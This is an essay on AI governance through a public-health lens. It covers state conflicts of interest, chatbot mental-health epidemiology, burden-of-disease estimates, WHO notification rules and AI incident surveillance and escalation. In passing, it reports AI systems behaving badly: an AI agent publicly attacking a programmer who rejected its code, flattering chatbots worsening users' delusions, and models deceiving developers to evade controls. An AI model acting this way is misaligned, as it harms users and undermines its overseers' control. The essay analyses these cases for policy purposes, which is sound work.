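A government that owns part of an industry cannot keep it at a distance. In China, one organisation both regulates and sells tobacco, and China ties with the Philippines for the worst score in Assunta's index for industry involvement in policymaking. The Japanese state owns about a third of Japan Tobacco, and the company's international arm has lobbied Japanese embassies in at least seven countries to promote its business. China and Japan are both parties to the convention, so Article 5.3 binds them.

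Governments can also come to depend on AI companies without owning them, because ministries and armed forces use their systems. Birhane and colleagues describe governments as deeply dependent on the infrastructure of large technology companies. They also found four cases of officials in the United States and the United Kingdom who held stakes in companies while in office. Exclusion works for those officials, who can sell their shares or leave the job, but it doesn't end a government's dependence. Publishing government contracts would at least show voters how much a ministry relies on one supplier.

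These measures do not help when the government as a whole has a conflict of interest. A defence ministry that relies on a company's model has reason to oppose any rule that might interrupt its access, even if the company never lobbies it. Independent funding does not help either, since public money is already paying for the model.

The most relevant advice in the tobacco guidelines is to separate the officials who regulate a state-owned company from those who manage it. The United States made a similar separation for nuclear power in 1974, when Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted the industry and regulated its safety, and created a new safety regulator. An AI treaty could require each party to keep its AI regulator apart from the ministries that own, buy or promote AI. China's record on tobacco suggests that a government can accept such a rule and still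 leave one organisation both regulating and running the industry.

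## Exposure and cause: what can be measured about AI and health

Even an AI regulator that its government shields well from companies has to know how much harm their products do and to whom. Health researchers answer such questions by measuring people's exposure, comparing the health of those with more and less of it, and ruling out other explanations for any difference. They have barely begun to do this for AI. In April 2026, Harsh Parikh of Yale University and five colleagues proposed a method in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*. They found that no nationally representative survey at the time linked people's use of AI to their health.

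### Ambient and personal exposure

Parikh and colleagues borrow their main distinction from research on air pollution, where ambient exposure means the concentration of a pollutant in the air a neighbourhood shares, and personal exposure means the amount one resident breathes in. Two neighbours can have the same ambient exposure but very different personal exposure, because one cycles to work along a main road and the other stays indoors.

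Ambient AI exposure comes from the algorithms that rank search results, fill news feeds, score credit applications and set waiting times in emergency departments. A woman who has never opened ChatGPT is exposed this way if her insurer uses AI to judge her claim. Personal exposure comes from choosing to use AI, for example by asking a chatbot about a rash or confiding in one after an argument. Unlike air pollution, which varies from place to place, AI exposure can change for millions of people in many countries on the same day when a widely used model is updated.

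Parikh and colleagues suggest regulation for ambient exposure and education for personal exposure. This division is too simple, because a company's design choices also shape what happens in private conversations. They come close to acknowledging this when they compare AI use with drinking, which depends on both people's tastes and the tax on alcohol.

AI can play four roles in an explanation of why people fall ill. It can be the exposure itself, as when a teenager's daily use of a companion chatbot affects her mood. It can be a confounder, meaning something that influences both the suspected cause and the illness and so distorts the apparent link between them. A study of social media and depression has this problem if it ignores the algorithms that choose what each user sees. AI can also be a mediator, a step between a cause and its effect. For example, richer people may buy better AI tools,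 get better health information and stay healthier. It can also be an effect modifier, which strengthens or weakens the effect of some other cause. Good diagnostic software, for instance, might reduce the harm from a doctor's inexperience.

Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence yet for AI as a mediator or effect modifier. The mediator role still matters for policy because access to AI is uneven. In a survey of 1,163 American adults, 73% of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a university degree. If AI improves health, it could widen the existing health gap between these groups, and a regulator who looked only for harm among users would miss this.

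Cigarettes are a fairly simple exposure. Two people who smoke twenty a day take in much the same chemicals, and no amount is good for the lungs. A chatbot writes something new for each user and adapts to what they type, so an hour with it may mean help with algebra for one teenager and a discussion of self-harm for another. Companies also keep changing the underlying model. Moderate use may help while heavy use harms. Total hours of AI use are therefore a poor measure of risk, and Parikh and colleagues would also record which tools people can get and use, for what purpose, and how much they rely on them.

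AI also breaks two assumptions behind the usual statistical methods. One is that a treatment given to one person does not affect anyone else. Recommendation algorithms learn from everybody's behaviour, so one teenager's clicks can alter what her classmates see. The other is that everyone in the treated group gets the same treatment, as patients in a drug trial get the same pill. A chatbot that adapts to each user gives each of them a different treatment.

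### A study of chatbots and depression in adolescents

To show how the method would work, Parikh and colleagues sketch a study of whether sustained chatbot use causes depression. Researchers would recruit adolescents aged 13 to 17 who had never been diagnosed with depression. Over 12 months they would track the participants' chatbot use through self-reports and phone usage logs. They would then count how many became depressed, meaning a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a standard questionnaire for teenagers. The analysis would adjust for earlier mental health, family income, social media use and friendships.

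The hardest obstacle is that teenagers may turn to chatbots because they are becoming depressed. Leaving out those with a diagnosis does not solve this, since many people feel low for months before they see a doctor. Researchers would have to measure mood and chatbot use repeatedly and see which changed first. They would also have to decide how to account for what chatbot use replaces, since the effect of an evening with a chatbot depends on whether the teenager would otherwise have spent it with friends, on social media or alone.

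The product may also change during the study. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model that October. In automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI rated 92% of the new version's responses acceptable, up from 27% for the previous version. The company chose hard cases and judged the responses by its own guidelines, so neither figure describes ordinary use. A study that ran through that autumn would still have averaged the effects of two quite different products.

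Depression is also common even without chatbots. In 2023, 18.1% of American adolescents had a major depressive episode, according to *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). If heavy chatbot use raised that yearly risk by a twentieth, to 19.0%, the standard formula shows that researchers would need about 29,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more in practice, because a study that excluded anyone with an earlier diagnosis would see fewer new cases. Most studies could miss a rise this small, yet it would mean about 9,000 extra cases among every million heavy users, which could matter to a health ministry.

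Short experiments avoid the problem of who chooses to use chatbots, but they usually measure one task and its immediate result. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying diet by watching people eat a single meal in a laboratory. They place more hope in natural experiments, in which a new law or product change alters some people's exposure but not others'. American states are creating some of these through legislation. In 2026 state legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). Researchers could compare teenagers in states with and without such laws, although, as with tobacco, states that pass strict laws probably differ in other ways too.

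A product update is a weaker natural experiment if the company releases it to everyone at once, because nobody is left for comparison. Companies can avoid this by giving an update to a random sample of users first. They also hold the detailed usage records. Drug manufacturers have to monitor the safety of their medicines after release and report what they find to the authorities, and Parikh and colleagues want equivalent duties for AI companies. Usage records alone would not be enough, though, because they cover only users.

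### From a share of users to a number of people

The best-known figures on chatbots and mental health come from records of this kind. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimated that 0.15% had conversations that included explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

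OpenAI's article gave only percentages. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* multiplied them by the company's total of more than 800 million weekly users, which gives 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with indicators of suicidal planning. The figure for emotional attachment is also 1.2 million. These groups overlap, so between 1.2 million and just under 3 million people are in at least one of them.

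The percentages are uncertain. OpenAI warns that its system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease. If an illness affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is right 99% of the time, testing a million people would correctly identify 99 of the 100 who were ill, but it would also flag about 10,000 who were healthy. OpenAI's system may be much more accurate than this test, but it must also miss people who hide their distress. The company expects the estimates to change as its methods improve, so a rise or fall in later figures might reflect a new definition.

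The figures count people in distress who used ChatGPT in a given week, so even if they were perfectly accurate, they would not show how many people it had harmed. Some of these people might have been in the same state without it, some might have become worse because of it, and some might have called a helpline because it gave them the number. To separate these groups, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who did not use ChatGPT, or with themselves before they started. The total of 1.2 million is a good reason for OpenAI to test how its model responds to suicidal users, since even a small rate of bad replies would reach thousands of people. But it would be wrong to cite it in a treaty's preamble as the number of people AI had made suicidal.

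Redacción Médica's *La ‘pandemia’ de los chatbots de salud* (2026) reports that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, also argues that tiny percentages of users on such large platforms can mean more than a million people who are emotionally dependent or in crisis. The OECD also stressed that chatbots have potential benefits and that the evidence has gaps.

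### What trials and surveys have found

Researchers disagree even on how many people use AI for their mental health. In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) reviewed published estimates and found that they ranged from 3% to 70% of AI users. Their own estimate is 27%, but they warn that the sources define such use differently. In a survey of 19,000 adults in 18 countries for the insurer AXA, more than six in ten sought mental health advice from AI, according to Euronews (2026). About 45% were dissatisfied with the advice. The research organisation RAND found that the share of young Americans who ask chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from about 13% in early 2025 to 19% that November (Health Tech World, *One in five young people rely on chatbots for health advice*, 2026).

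The strongest evidence of any effect comes from randomised trials, and it is mostly favourable. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) summarises a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College, who randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to four weeks with the chatbot or to a waiting list. In the Therabot group, depression symptoms fell by about 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns linked to eating disorders by 19%. People on a waiting list know they are not being treated, which tends to make any treatment look more effective. *The risks of AI-generated health advice*, an editorial in the journal *eClinicalMedicine*, points out that the trial did not compare Therabot with standard therapy. Clinicians also supervised the chatbot throughout, and the public cannot download it.

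A wider analysis of 39 randomised trials of chatbots, which SmarterArticles also describes, found smaller benefits. Depression improved by 0.31 standard deviations across 38 trials with 7,401 participants, and anxiety by 0.28 across 34 trials with 7,621. The depression result means that a randomly chosen chatbot user would have milder depression than a randomly chosen person in the comparison group about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Thirty-five of the trials had a high risk of bias, largely because participants know whether they are talking to a chatbot. The depression results also showed signs that studies with disappointing findings had gone unpublished. In a separate study from 2024, any benefit had disappeared three months later.

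These modest gains could still matter where the alternative is no care. Fewer than one in ten people with depression or anxiety in low-income countries receive any treatment, compared with more than half in rich ones. But researchers mostly test purpose-built products rather than the general-purpose ones that people mostly confide in. A review of 160 studies of mental health chatbots from 2020 to 2024 found that only 16% of the studies of chatbots built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, had tested whether patients' symptoms improved. In November 2026, GAO listed unproven effectiveness among the main challenges and reported that experts think it is too early to replace professional care with any chatbot, although some companies are running randomised trials.

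Tests of general-purpose chatbots have mainly measured the quality of their answers. In a study described by SmarterArticles, 16 doctors graded 888 replies to questions written in the style of real patients. They rated 21.6% of replies from the best system, Anthropic's Claude, as problematic, and 43.2% of those from the worst, Meta's Llama. They judged 13.5% of replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o unsafe. The *eClinicalMedicine* editorial cites a trial in which chatbots alone identified the right condition in 95% of medical scenarios, but members of the public using chatbots did so in only 35% of the same scenarios. Testing a model alone can therefore badly overstate how much it helps people. In another evaluation, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research that found chatbots are good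 at recognising distress but often fail to refer users to help.

These tests show what could go wrong when a model gives a bad reply, but they don't measure how many patients acted on such replies. Companies have also released newer models since many of the tests, and those may do better or worse.

Studies of people who already use chatbots find more worrying patterns, but their designs are weaker. In a survey of 1,500 people by Harvard and Rutgers researchers, chatbot use was associated with depression, anxiety and not consulting a doctor. Libertad Digital's *El peligro de usar ChatGPT como psicólogo* (2026) reported the survey under a headline stating that ChatGPT makes depression worse in young people. The survey cannot establish that ChatGPT has this effect, because depressed people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot and less able to get a doctor's appointment.

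The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI to summarise reports, sometimes also treats a correlation as a cause. OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Increased Loneliness and Poorer Well-Being* (2026) reports that Stanford University researchers linked intensive use of AI companions to loneliness and lower well-being, especially in people with few offline friends. The monitor classified this as a case in which AI had directly led to psychological harm, although lonely people may just use companions more. OECD's *Study Links Prolonged Use of AI Chatbot Replika to Increased Anxiety* (2026) reports that researchers at Aalto University in Finland analysed Reddit posts and interviews and saw growing signs of distress among users of the companion app Replika. Changes over time are more informative than a single survey, but people who write about Replika on Reddit may not be typical users.

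The most specific concern is about people who are already seriously ill. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) describes a study of 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. The study found that chatbots can worsen delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts by reinforcing harmful beliefs. The 54,000 figure is the number of patients studied, not the number harmed. The mechanism is plausible, since a flattering chatbot is dangerous for someone with delusions.

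Reviews of the field are cautious. A team that searched 3,137 papers found 119 on the mental health harms of chatbots built on large language models. SmarterArticles reports that the team catalogued 22 types of harm but could not establish how often the errors and flattery behind them occur, or how these affect users. In August, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, called the science "complex". Chatbots probably help some people with mild or moderate symptoms for a few weeks and endanger some people in crisis, but their overall effect on the hundreds of millions who use them is still unknown.

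### How the evidence compares with smoking

The evidence against cigarettes was far stronger by the time governments acted. In Doll and Hill's 1950 comparison of hospital patients, the odds of having smoked were about 14 times higher among men with lung cancer than among the other men. Doll and Hill then followed British doctors and found that the death rate from lung cancer rose with the amount smoked. In their 1956 results, the annual rate was 0.07 per thousand among non-smokers and 1.66 per thousand among men who smoked 25 grams or more of tobacco a day, about 24 times as high. The committee that advised the US Surgeon General in 1964 had seven studies covering more than a million men in total, in which smokers were on average about ten times as likely as non-smokers to die of lung cancer.

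No comparable evidence exists for chatbots. No large study has followed users for years, researchers have not established how risk changes with the amount of use, and the best trials point towards a benefit. A tenfold difference is also hard to explain by some other trait that smokers share, whereas loneliness or earlier depression could easily explain a modest difference between heavy chatbot users and other people.

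Smoking researchers also had the advantage that patients knew roughly how many cigarettes they smoked. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a man of 60 who consulted ChatGPT because he wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned of the chatbot only after days of treatment and could never retrieve the conversation. If a chatbot wrongly reassures a patient, the patient may never connect a late diagnosis with that conversation. Doctors could learn more about exposure with little effort by asking patients about chatbots, as they already ask about smoking.

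Good evidence on AI could arrive much faster than it did for tobacco. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, while a chatbot's effect on mood might appear within months. A company could also randomly give some users a less flattering version of its chatbot and compare how they fared, whereas assigning people to smoke for a year would be unethical. Governments can act on weaker evidence when a measure is cheap and easy to reverse, as American states have evidently decided to do. Still, the comparison with smoking weakens one argument for an AI treaty, that the evidence is already as strong as the evidence for the tobacco convention was.

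### Burden of disease and what it leaves out

Health agencies compare very different threats by estimating each one's burden of disease, meaning the death and illness attributed to it. The usual unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which represents one lost year of healthy life. Researchers multiply the years people live with an illness by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death), then add the years people lose by dying early. The weight for moderate depression is about 0.4, so someone who has it for six months loses 0.2 of a healthy year.

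Take an imaginary country where 100,000 teenagers have a six-month depressive episode each year and 100 die by suicide, each losing about 70 years of life. The illness costs 20,000 healthy years (100,000 × 0.5 × 0.4) and the deaths cost 7,000, making 27,000 in all. To attribute part of this to chatbots, researchers need to know how many teenagers use them and how much that use changes the risk. In the United States one in three teenagers uses a chatbot daily, according to National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*. Suppose the share is the same in the imaginary country and that daily use raises the risk of both depression and suicide by 15%. The standard formula is

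attributable share = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1)),

where p is the proportion exposed and R is their risk relative to everyone else's. With p at one third and R at 1.15, the share is 4.8%, or about 1,290 healthy years lost to chatbots every year.

If daily use instead lowered the risk by 15%, the same calculation would show chatbots saving about 1,420 healthy years. The result depends almost entirely on R, which researchers do not know for AI. An official estimate of AI's burden published today would look precise but rest on a guess. AI is also already used to produce burden estimates. Parikh and colleagues point out that in places where many people die outside the health system, algorithms assign the causes of death that go into these estimates.

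Better studies would still leave out much of the ordinary harm that AI does. DALYs include suicides, injuries, poisonings and diagnosed mental illness. They would include the man who ate sodium bromide, though a few weeks of illness would add only a tiny fraction of a year. Sexual deepfakes would count only if the victim developed depression or another illness, or harmed herself. Her humiliation and loss of reputation would not count, although WHO's broad definition of health covers them. Loneliness and emotional dependence on a chatbot, which the experts at the January 2026 workshop wanted governments to monitor, are not counted as diseases either.

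Health statistics often record the effects of algorithmic discrimination under other categories. Parikh and colleagues cite a hospital algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were because developers had trained it on past health spending. If patients went without care as a result, the statistics would record the harm as diabetes or heart disease, with nothing to connect it to the algorithm. A family that an algorithm unfairly refused a mortgage might not become ill, and so would not appear in the statistics.

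Fraud and lost work are also hard to capture in a count of healthy years lost. The count would include a pensioner who loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice only if the shock made her ill, and a translator who loses income as clients switch to AI only if he became depressed or could no longer afford treatment. Police records, bank losses and employment statistics measure these harms directly and much sooner.

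Of the harms AI could cause, concentrated power is the hardest to measure in terms of illness. If a handful of companies controlled the systems that governments, hospitals and newspapers relied on, citizens could lose much of their say over public decisions without anyone falling ill. A treaty body that ranked AI harms by burden of disease would put this at the bottom of its list, along with any disaster that had not yet happened. Competition authorities and courts can act against excessive corporate power without showing that it has made anyone sick.

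## Surveillance and notification: which AI harms would be reported

Estimates of burden appear years after the harm, so health agencies also use two faster tools. Surveillance, which the tobacco convention also requires, tracks a rate over time, such as the number of flu cases doctors see each week. Notification is a duty to tell an authority about a particular event, sometimes a single case, soon after it is discovered. Countries need both because weekly fever totals would hide a single case of smallpox, and officials don't need a separate report of every flu case. AI governance has early versions of both. Researchers and volunteers collect public reports of AI incidents, and new laws require companies to report the most serious ones to governments.

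### How the International Health Regulations work

The International Health Regulations oblige states to detect health emergencies and notify WHO of them. Earlier versions, dating back to 1951, covered a few named infections. The World Health Assembly rewrote the rules in 2005, after an outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) showed they were out of date. The latest text, in the Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), covers any illness that could do significant harm, "irrespective of origin or source", so it applies to chemical leaks and laboratory accidents as well as natural epidemics.

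Each state must be able to assess an urgent event within 48 hours. If the event is notifiable, the state then has 24 hours to tell WHO. Annex 2 of the regulations contains a flow chart, called the decision instrument, for working out which events to notify. Four diseases skip the assessment. States must notify WHO of a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza, whatever the circumstances. For a second group of diseases, which includes cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, and for any other worrying event, officials answer four questions:

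- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

An event is notifiable if the answer to at least two of the questions is yes. The guidance on the first question includes events that pose a significant risk "even if no or very few human cases have yet been identified". Officials must also assess outbreaks of unknown cause.

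Under the regulations, WHO may use reports from sources other than governments, such as the press, and ask the state concerned to verify them. The state must begin doing so within 24 hours. If a state refuses WHO's help with a grave risk, WHO should share what it knows with other states. Otherwise, WHO keeps official notifications confidential until certain conditions are met, such as WHO confirming that the disease is spreading internationally.

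WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern, meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. He consults the affected state and a committee of experts, then issues temporary recommendations. These are advisory and expire after three months unless he renews them.

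The most recent example shows that the Director-General can declare an emergency when little harm has been confirmed. He did so on 17 May 2026 over Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports eight laboratory-confirmed cases in the Congolese province of Ituri, along with another 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Two travellers had also tested positive in Uganda's capital. The Director-General acted because other signs, including eight positives among the first 13 samples, suggested a much larger outbreak. He acted before the expert committee met, and its recommendations followed on 22 May in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

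The 2024 amendments added a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. It applies only to communicable diseases that are spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial disruption, or are at high risk of doing so. The Ebola epidemic did not qualify. The amendments also require each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, and they create a committee of states that helps with compliance but has no power to punish.

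The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for every state that had not opted out. The United States had rejected them in July, claiming in a joint statement published by its health department (HHS, 2025) that WHO would gain the power to order global lockdowns. The text does not support that claim, since it defines WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called the rejections misguided and reported that a few other countries had also opted out, mainly to protect their sovereignty. An opt-out rule brings in governments that would never act to ratify a treaty, but it cannot bind a state that rejects the amendments, as the United States did.

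The regulations already cover some disasters that AI might help to cause. A state would have to notify WHO of a smallpox case whether the virus came from nature or from someone who had used a chatbot to make it. A lawyer might argue that a chatbot giving out workable instructions for making such a virus is itself an "event", which the regulations define to include an occurrence that creates a potential for disease. But health ministries could not easily detect that event, so a government would have to learn of it from a company before notifying WHO.

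The decision instrument is poorly suited to emotional dependence on chatbots. If this dependence does serious harm and the same products are sold everywhere, officials could always answer yes to the questions about impact and international spread. Those two answers would oblige every country to keep notifying WHO indefinitely, and WHO would learn nothing new from the notifications.

### Reading AI incidents as case counts

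The AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mainly on news reports, contained 1,200 incidents in October 2025. A rise in such a count could mean that AI systems are becoming more dangerous, that more people are using them, or that journalists are paying more attention. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) tried to separate these explanations with the methods epidemiologists use on incomplete case counts.

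The researchers corrected the incident counts in three ways. They first adjusted for reporting delays. If past experience suggests that only half of a month's incidents reach the database within three months, ten incidents recorded by then probably mean about twenty occurred. They also divided incidents by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, and adjusted for media attention, using data such as how often people searched Google for the topic.

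They then sorted each month into one of six phases:

| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are scattered and their rate is very low |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use of the technology, without effective controls |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents settle at a persistently high rate |
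| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them fewer and less severe |
| Rare, mitigated | Controls work well and incidents are few and mild |

A government might respond differently in each phase, only monitoring a rare harm but demanding audits and compulsory reports for one that is expanding rapidly. A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for example when a safeguard stops working.

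The researchers could check the method on self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and to disclose the miles they drive. The database held 75 self-driving car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, based on 565 media reports, and more than half of the months had none. The mean delay between an incident and its report was 170 days, but some very late reports raise that average. The researchers' fitted delay model implies a median of about 17 days. Even so, an official who looked at the latest few months would see too few incidents and might wrongly conclude that the roads had become safer.

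In the years covered by both the database and the state's records, the database recorded no more than four incidents in any month and none in over half of the months, while the state received between one and 22 collision reports every month. When the researchers applied the same rules to both sets of figures, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, but the number per million miles driven fell. The fall was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer. It suggests that incidents continued because the fleet grew, rather than because the cars became more dangerous.

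Abraham and colleagues concluded that these models cannot determine a phase without expert judgement. News reports cover what journalists find interesting, and models that use only those reports do not account for how many cars are on the road or whether a person was supervising them. The researchers therefore reread the incidents as an expert panel might. They excluded Tesla cars, which drivers supervise, and looked for incidents that showed a change in how widely companies were operating. They chose Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, a crash in 2022 after its rival Cruise had begun to expand there, and the 2023 accident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, after which the company left the market. The last two roughly mark the period of highest risk in the state's records.

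This is a weak test of expert judgement, because the researchers ran it themselves when they already had the state's data, and no outside panel repeated it. They also acknowledge that it identified changes in the size of the fleets, not in the safety of the cars. The case for compulsory reporting is stronger, because California's collision reports and mileage data supplied what the database lacked.

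Nobody keeps comparable records for deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents and estimated exposure from the number of "stars" that programmers had given eight deepfake projects on the software site GitHub, which is a better measure of developers' interest than of use. After their corrections, the risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. Under the study's six-phase rules, this period counted as endemic and mitigated, but the researchers called it unmitigated because nobody has shown that any measure has reduced the underlying risk. Their reason is sensible, but the choice shows how much a phase label depends on the judgement of the people who assign it.

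People can also give a label more authority than it deserves. In early 2026, the database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model", and four days later *The Guardian* reported that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Health agencies face the same problem when they announce phases, but they can usually rely on laboratory tests.

### A stress test of the triggers

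Surveillance shows trends over time, but notification requires someone to judge a particular incident quickly. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and tried them on ten incidents. The possible results were "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (countries should share information or offer help) and "discard" (no international response is needed).

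The criteria work as a flow chart, much like Annex 2:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does the law exclude this field, as it often does with military uses?
3. Has AI helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone stolen a model's parameters, or has its developer lost control of it? Any of these escalates the incident immediately, even if nobody has been hurt.
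4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that officials should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe (Level 4) or catastrophic (Level 5)?
6. Does containing the incident require other countries?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Five of the incidents ended in escalation, two in an alert and three in a discard:

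| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers backed by a state used Claude for espionage against several countries | Escalate | Met the immediate trigger |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised fake images of real people, including children | Escalate | Severe when officials judged the images together |
| Researchers got into an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
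| Users of several chatbots suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when officials judged the cases together |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | A warning sign without severe harm |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military use |
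| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI might have helped to detect the danger but did not cause it |
| Russian military intelligence used AI to produce fake news | Escalate | A pattern that crossed borders and was hard to reverse |
| A pro-Russian network planted false stories for chatbots to learn from | Escalate | Same kind of harm, affecting ten major chatbots |

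The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as the espionage. The ricin case shows a weakness in the first criterion, which tests for AI's role. Investigators may not learn for months whether a suspect used a chatbot, so an incident can be ruled out while a warning would still be useful. The International Health Regulations take a safer approach, under which events are assessed even when their cause is unknown.

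The results for Grok and for psychological harm also needed more judgement than the flow chart suggests. On the researchers' numerical scale, the harm in both cases reached only Level 3 in each category, but escalation at the fifth criterion requires Level 4. Gomez and colleagues treated the grouped incidents as severe anyway, noting that regulators had plainly done so. The scale has no proper place for distress, dependence or humiliation, and no way to add up moderate harms of several kinds.

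The researchers chose the incidents, wrote the criteria and applied them, so the test cannot show how often officials would get the answer right. It is more useful for finding where particular rules would fail. The researchers recommend exercises in which regulators, companies and others work through the cases.

### Waiting for confirmed harm

Many current rules require a company to report an incident only after harm has occurred. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, covers the theft of a model's parameters only if it results in death, injury or property damage. All four categories of "serious incident" in the EU AI Act also require actual harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues found only one clause in the two laws that applies without confirmed harm, an SB 53 provision on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

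No single party can see the whole chain of events that leads to an AI harm. A developer may find that its chatbot has helped someone design a weapon, but it cannot see what the user does next. A hospital may treat the victims without knowing that a chatbot was involved. If the developer has to wait for news of injuries before reporting, its report may come too late to prevent them.

Gomez and colleagues therefore want companies to report certain events immediately, and they cite smallpox as the precedent. They would limit this duty to cases where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. The comparison is useful but imperfect. When a state notifies WHO of smallpox, someone already has the disease, and doctors know from centuries of experience what it can do. Nobody has similar experience of stolen AI models, so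 officials would have to accept more false alarms. That seems reasonable while the list is short and each report takes a company only a few hours, whether or not early reports would be enough to prevent a loss of control.

Thresholds can also be too high. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues imagine a security breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users and falls below both figures. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at EU financial firms, has lower and more varied thresholds, including whether a failure affects 100,000 clients or lasts more than 24 hours. It also requires firms to assess together any failures that share a root cause. At its peak Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual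 images an hour, and a rule that judged each image separately could miss the scale of the abuse.

### Standing conditions and a tolerance on a rate

Counting related incidents together does not solve the problem of standing conditions, which have no starting event. For example, chatbots may have worsened some users' delusions this week, last week and a year ago. Gomez and colleagues point out that a trigger that responds to such a harm will always be on, and one that ignores it will never detect anything.

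One proposal is to adapt a method that banks already use for fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month, so it sets a tolerable level of losses and investigates when losses exceed it. A regulator could similarly require an AI company to report an abnormal change in how often, how severely or among whom a harm occurs. The company and regulator would first have to agree on what counts as the harm, then measure it continuously before setting the tolerance.

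Suppose a chatbot has ten million weekly users in one country, and the company's detection system flags 0.15% of them, or 15,000 people, in a normal week. OpenAI has given this share for signs of suicidal planning. The regulator requires the company to report any single week above 0.18% and any run of four weeks above 0.165%. After an update, the rate rises to 0.17%, or 2,000 more people a week, and stays there. This is below the single-week limit, but the company has to report it after four weeks.

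Now suppose that the rate stays at 0.15% while the number of users grows to 12 million. The system detects 18,000 people a week, but the company does not have to report anything, because the risk to each user has not changed. Abraham and colleagues corrected for miles driven in the same way. A health ministry would still want to know about the extra 3,000 people, since they may need help, so the company should publish the total as well as the rate.

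With ten million users, random variation would typically move the rate by about 0.001 percentage points a week, so chance would rarely cause a false alarm in this example. A change in the detection system is more likely to cause one, so the company should run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks before switching. A frightening news story could also raise the rate, so the regulator should treat a breach of the tolerance as a reason to investigate.

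The starting rate matters even more. If the regulator accepts 0.15% as normal, the company never has to notify anyone about the first 15,000 people. If the regulator also compares each quarter only with the previous one, a slow rise can go unreported. At 5% a quarter, the rate would more than double in four years, to about 0.33%, without ever exceeding the previous quarter's rate by a fifth. Regulators could avoid this by comparing every quarter with the same fixed date and lowering the tolerance over time. Gomez and colleagues warn that without agreed rules each developer will in effect choose its own starting rate.

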